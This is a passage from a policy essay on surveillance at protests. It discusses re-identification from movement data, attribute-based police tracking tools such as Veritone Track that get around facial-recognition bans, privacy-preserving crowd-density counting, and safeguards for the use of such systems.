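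A unique trace doesn't identify anyone until someone matches it with information that does, but a small amount of information can be enough. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* recounts how paparazzi photographs that showed a taxi's number made it possible to trace celebrities in a supposedly anonymous set of New York taxi trips.

Hiding the real places and dates offers little protection either. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi, 2025) showed this with 100,000 phone traces from an unnamed part of Japan. It compared the density of the traces with population maps of Japan's ten largest cities, trying every flip and quarter-turn, and found a near-perfect match with Nagoya. The traces also showed five days off outside weekends, which matched the Japanese holiday calendar only if the data began on 15 September 2019. With that start date, a sudden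 drop in activity fell on the day of Typhoon Hagibis. Someone who knew where a person lived and worked could then look for that person's trace. The paper also tested three ways of protecting the data and found that settings strong enough to protect it made it useless for analysis.

The phone results don't apply directly to a march. Phone traces cover weeks or months and show where people sleep and work, whereas a camera above a square may follow someone for ten minutes and never record where they live. But a well-calibrated camera can place people within a metre or so and a second, compared with about a square kilometre and an hour for the phone data in the 2021 study. With that precision, a single photograph can narrow the search to a handful of people.

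Suppose a camera tracks 5,000 people in a square to within 1 metre, and a protester posts a photo that shows exactly when and where they stood. At two people per square metre, about six tracks fit the photo, because a circle with a radius of 1 metre covers about 3.1 square metres. Half an hour later, the protester posts another such photo. If the crowd has mixed freely, the chance that any of the wrong tracks also fits the second photo is under 1%, so the two photos almost certainly identify the protester's track.

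This kind of search is harder in real crowds. Friends stay side by side, so both photos might fit several of them. The tracker also has to follow the same person for the whole half-hour. If it had a 95% chance of doing so each minute, it would succeed about 21% of the time. It would probably do worse in a packed march, where people constantly block one another from the camera's view.

The privacy risk of movement analysis depends on how long tracking lasts and what other data is combined with it. *Framework for Network-Constrained Tracking of Cyclists and Pedestrians* (2022) warns that longer tracking and extra sources, such as household addresses, make it easier to work out who someone is. Privacy International (2026) describes the simplest route, in which police use software that tracks a face to follow an unidentified protester from a rally to their home or car, and so get an address or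 number plate without searching any face database. A ten-minute track that the system deletes at once poses a fairly small risk, but if tracking continues across a city, or police store the track for a month, the risk is close to that of identification and the law should treat it that way.

Replacing names with code numbers does not reliably keep movement data anonymous. *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* (2019) calls the practice "basically useless" once someone can compare the data with named records. It notes that Transport for London refused, for that reason, to release a set of journeys coded this way.

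### Coats, boots and backpacks

If the law restricts only biometric identification, police have a reason to buy software that finds people by other features. Veritone, a US video-analytics company, sells one such product called Track. An officer chooses a body size, gender, hair colour and style, clothing, shoes or accessories, and the software finds matching people in recorded video. It then assembles a timeline of one person's movements across cameras. MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025) reports that Track had 400 customers, including police departments and universities, and that federal prosecutors had begun using it in August 2024. Police can add drone and body-camera footage and public YouTube videos. Veritone demonstrated Track on video that included the January 6 riot at the US Capitol.

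Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, said the vision behind Track was to help find criminals even "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". Veritone says the product uses no biometrics, according to Biometric Update's *Veritone Track updated to include AI-assisted vehicle tracking at scale*. The product update extended Track to vehicles, which it finds by make and model instead of number plate.

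This is good evidence that a company designed a product with face-recognition bans in mind, but weaker evidence that the bans caused police to buy it. The Marshall Project (2025) presents such tools as a way around the rules, but MIT Technology Review could not establish whether any place that bans face recognition had adopted Track. Veritone has customers in California, where San Francisco and Oakland have near-complete bans, but hundreds of other cities in the state have no such ban. Police may simply want a tool that works when a face is turned away. Jon Gacek, who runs Veritone's public-sector business, describes Track as a "culling tool" for finding the important parts of long videos.

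Police have also got round face recognition bans while still using face recognition, so a ban can fail even if no substitute exists. Police in cities with bans told reporters early on that there were loopholes, according to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021). Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) reports that some officers ask other agencies to run face searches for them, and that Virginia and New Orleans have reversed their bans.

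Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, says that "biometric" generally refers to fixed traits such as faces, gait and fingerprints, but that body size makes the distinction less clear. He adds that a person who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter has the same profile every day, so following them through stored video is "pretty equivalent to face recognition".

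That comparison is most convincing when someone wears distinctive clothes. If a description fits one person in 100, it fits about 100 people in a march of 10,000, and many more if the marchers have agreed to wear black. MIT Technology Review gives no error rates for Track, so it's unclear how often it follows the wrong person. Officers may stop that person, so such mistakes don't make a lighter rule safer.

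A law could close this gap by regulating how software searches video for a particular person or follows them through it, whatever feature it uses. The law would then apply whether the software matched a face, a walk or a red jacket, and lawmakers wouldn't need to amend it whenever a supplier found a new feature to match.

### Preventing a crush without following anyone

Supporters of lighter rules for movement analysis argue that lives are at stake, so it matters how much personal information crush prevention needs. Measuring density and flow requires only counts of people, and the crowd's slow circular motion at Pamplona is visible in raw video. Even for the pressure measure from Mina, software can estimate velocities by comparing consecutive frames and then discard both. None of these measures requires recognizing a person who was seen elsewhere in the crowd ten minutes earlier.

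Individual tracks are useful for other work, such as finding out which routes people take across a site and how long the crossing takes. Organisers can learn this from a sample at an earlier event and rarely need it live at a march.

A camera could therefore do the counting itself and send only numbers to the control room. However, counts on a very fine grid can reveal a person's track. If one person crosses an empty public square and the camera reports the count for each square metre once a second, every count will be zero except for a single 1 that follows the person's path.

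The usual remedy is to withhold small counts. Suppose the grid has cells of 3 by 3 metres and the camera reports nothing for a cell with fewer than ten people. The highest density it could hide is nine people per cell, or one per square metre, which is not dangerous. At four per square metre, roughly where the Pamplona crowd began to oscillate, each cell would hold 36 people, so the camera would report them. Privacy and safety hardly conflict in this design, since a crush requires many people in one place.

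Organisers could also use LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) says LiDAR can avoid recording recognisable faces while keeping useful information about movement. But LiDAR does not guarantee anonymity. *Privacy-preserving Pedestrian Tracking using Distributed 3D LiDARs* (2023) cites earlier work on identifying people from LiDAR data.

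*AI4Citizens* (UN Innovation Network, 2026) describes a Norwegian-funded project that is exploring crowd monitoring and anomaly detection on anonymised street-camera footage. Blurring faces would not be enough to anonymise such footage, because a gait system can identify someone from just the outline of their body as they walk.

The control room also has to be able to check alerts, because software can miscount tightly packed people and a number alone doesn't show whether they are dancing or struggling to breathe. Safety staff need a live picture for this, even if nobody stores it. In most cities the same cameras already record for ordinary policing, and counting people on the camera itself doesn't protect privacy if the full video still goes to a police server.

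### Different rules for the four tools

Gait identification should fall under the same rules as face recognition, whether police use it live or on recordings. Its poor accuracy doesn't justify looser rules, since a false match can lead police to an innocent person. Lawmakers should make clear that the rules also cover software that uses gait to follow a marcher from one camera to another without identifying them by name, since it still tracks an individual.

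Predicting a person's path reveals little beyond what the tracking data already shows. A delivery robot that predicts a pedestrian's next few steps to avoid a collision, then deletes the data, does not need a judge's permission. A drone operator might use the same kind of prediction to keep one marcher in view for two hours. The rules should therefore govern the tracking, including how long it lasts, how many cameras it covers, and whether an operator chose the person. Following a chosen protester should require a stated suspicion and outside approval.

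Crowd density measurement can have lighter privacy rules if the output is a count on a coarse grid, but it needs stricter limits on how the counts are used. A high reading could justify opening a gate, slowing entry, stopping trains or sending medics. It should justify clearing the area only if there is a danger to life that those steps cannot relieve. Police could still disperse a crowd on other legal grounds, but they would have to state those grounds instead of citing the density reading.

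Anomaly alerts are too varied for one rule. An alert about a fire or a bag on a railway track concerns a place or an object and can be lightly regulated. An alert about someone's behaviour singles out that person and may send an officer to them. La Quadrature reports that the Paris transport operator tested a system at Les Halles station to detect people who had stood still for more than 300 seconds. According to Piédallu and colleagues, the French supplier Evitech listed frequent stops, moving too slowly, crouching and group size among "suspicious" behaviours. Almost anyone at a demonstration would fit one of those descriptions within an hour.

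At protests, police should not use models that learn what behavior is normal and flag departures from it, because even a model that works as designed may flag people just for assembling.

### Six safeguards and their drawbacks

**No use at political assemblies.** French deputies proposed this ban for the RIPOST law. It is easy to understand and fairly easy to check. The main objection is that protesters would have less protection from a crush than people at a concert. A 2024 text from the United Nations Human Rights Council treats preventing injury and death as part of managing an assembly properly. The disasters at Mina, Duisburg, Itaewon and Prayagraj did not happen at protests, but dense crowds move the same way whatever brought people there. The risk of a crush supports allowing density counts at a large march, but not alerts about behaviour. The ban also requires someone to decide which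 assemblies are political, which is difficult when a crowd has gathered for both football and a protest, as it had outside Old Trafford.

Under a rule that allows only aggregate output, the system reports how many people are in each cell of a map, so police cannot use it to follow anyone. It also cannot distinguish a few violent people from the crowd around them, but officers on the spot can usually see who they are, so this limitation seems acceptable. The rule does not stop police from using the counts to break up a peaceful crowd.

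A system could delete movement tracks within minutes and ordinary video within days, which would prevent most later searches for people who attended. But deletion also destroys evidence, including evidence of police violence, and evaluators need recordings to find events that the software missed. An independent body could keep footage after an injury or complaint, along with a small random sample for testing, so some images of protesters would survive, but not on police servers.

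Police could be required to publish counts of false alerts, missed events, and the stops, arrests and street closures that followed. But police keep the log, and their own response can distort it. Publication may also change nothing. Dumortier (2026), in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO*, notes that both members of parliament and the official evaluators found that the software had not contributed significantly to security at the Olympics. Parliament extended the trial anyway. Published counts would have more effect if permission lapsed automatically when an operator failed to meet a standard set in advance.

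**One option is to separate safety staff from police.** Stewards, medics or the fire service would see the density map, and police would receive only specific requests, such as to open a barrier at the north gate. This would make it harder to use a safety system for crowd control, but it could also delay the response in an emergency. At Itaewon and Prayagraj the response failed even though warnings had reportedly arrived, and often only the police have the people and the legal power to close a street. An automatic alert to everyone, including the police, when density passes a fixed threshold, like Seoul's, would reduce the delay, and the live map could still stay with the safety staff.

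Under independent authorisation, a judge or regulator would approve the purpose, area and duration before each use. A French prefect is not independent enough to do this, because prefects are responsible for public order. Privacy International also wants a human rights impact assessment before police acquire a system, and ECNL's *How does digital and AI-driven surveillance impact assembly and association rights?* recommends safeguards throughout the technology's life.

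La Quadrature's experience is the best argument against relying on approval alone. After about a decade of legal challenges, it reports that impact assessments, the CNIL's powers and public-information rules had not prevented authorities from breaking the law. When it won a challenge, the system had usually been running for some time. Flock's plate readers raise similar doubts about controls that depend on officers' honesty, such as requiring them to log a reason for each search. Chatellier (2026) reports in *Flock, l'entreprise de surveillance au cœur des controverses aux Etats-Unis* that cases of misuse multiplied in 2026 across Flock's network of 120,000 cameras, and that some customers ended their contracts.

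Technical limits would make authorisation harder to ignore. The software could require a code from the authorising body to start, process only the approved cameras and shut down when permission expired. If there were a sudden danger to life, staff could start the density count first and seek approval within 24 hours, as EU law already allows for urgent live identification. A crush can develop in minutes, so waiting for approval could defeat the purpose of density counting, which has the strongest case for use at protests.
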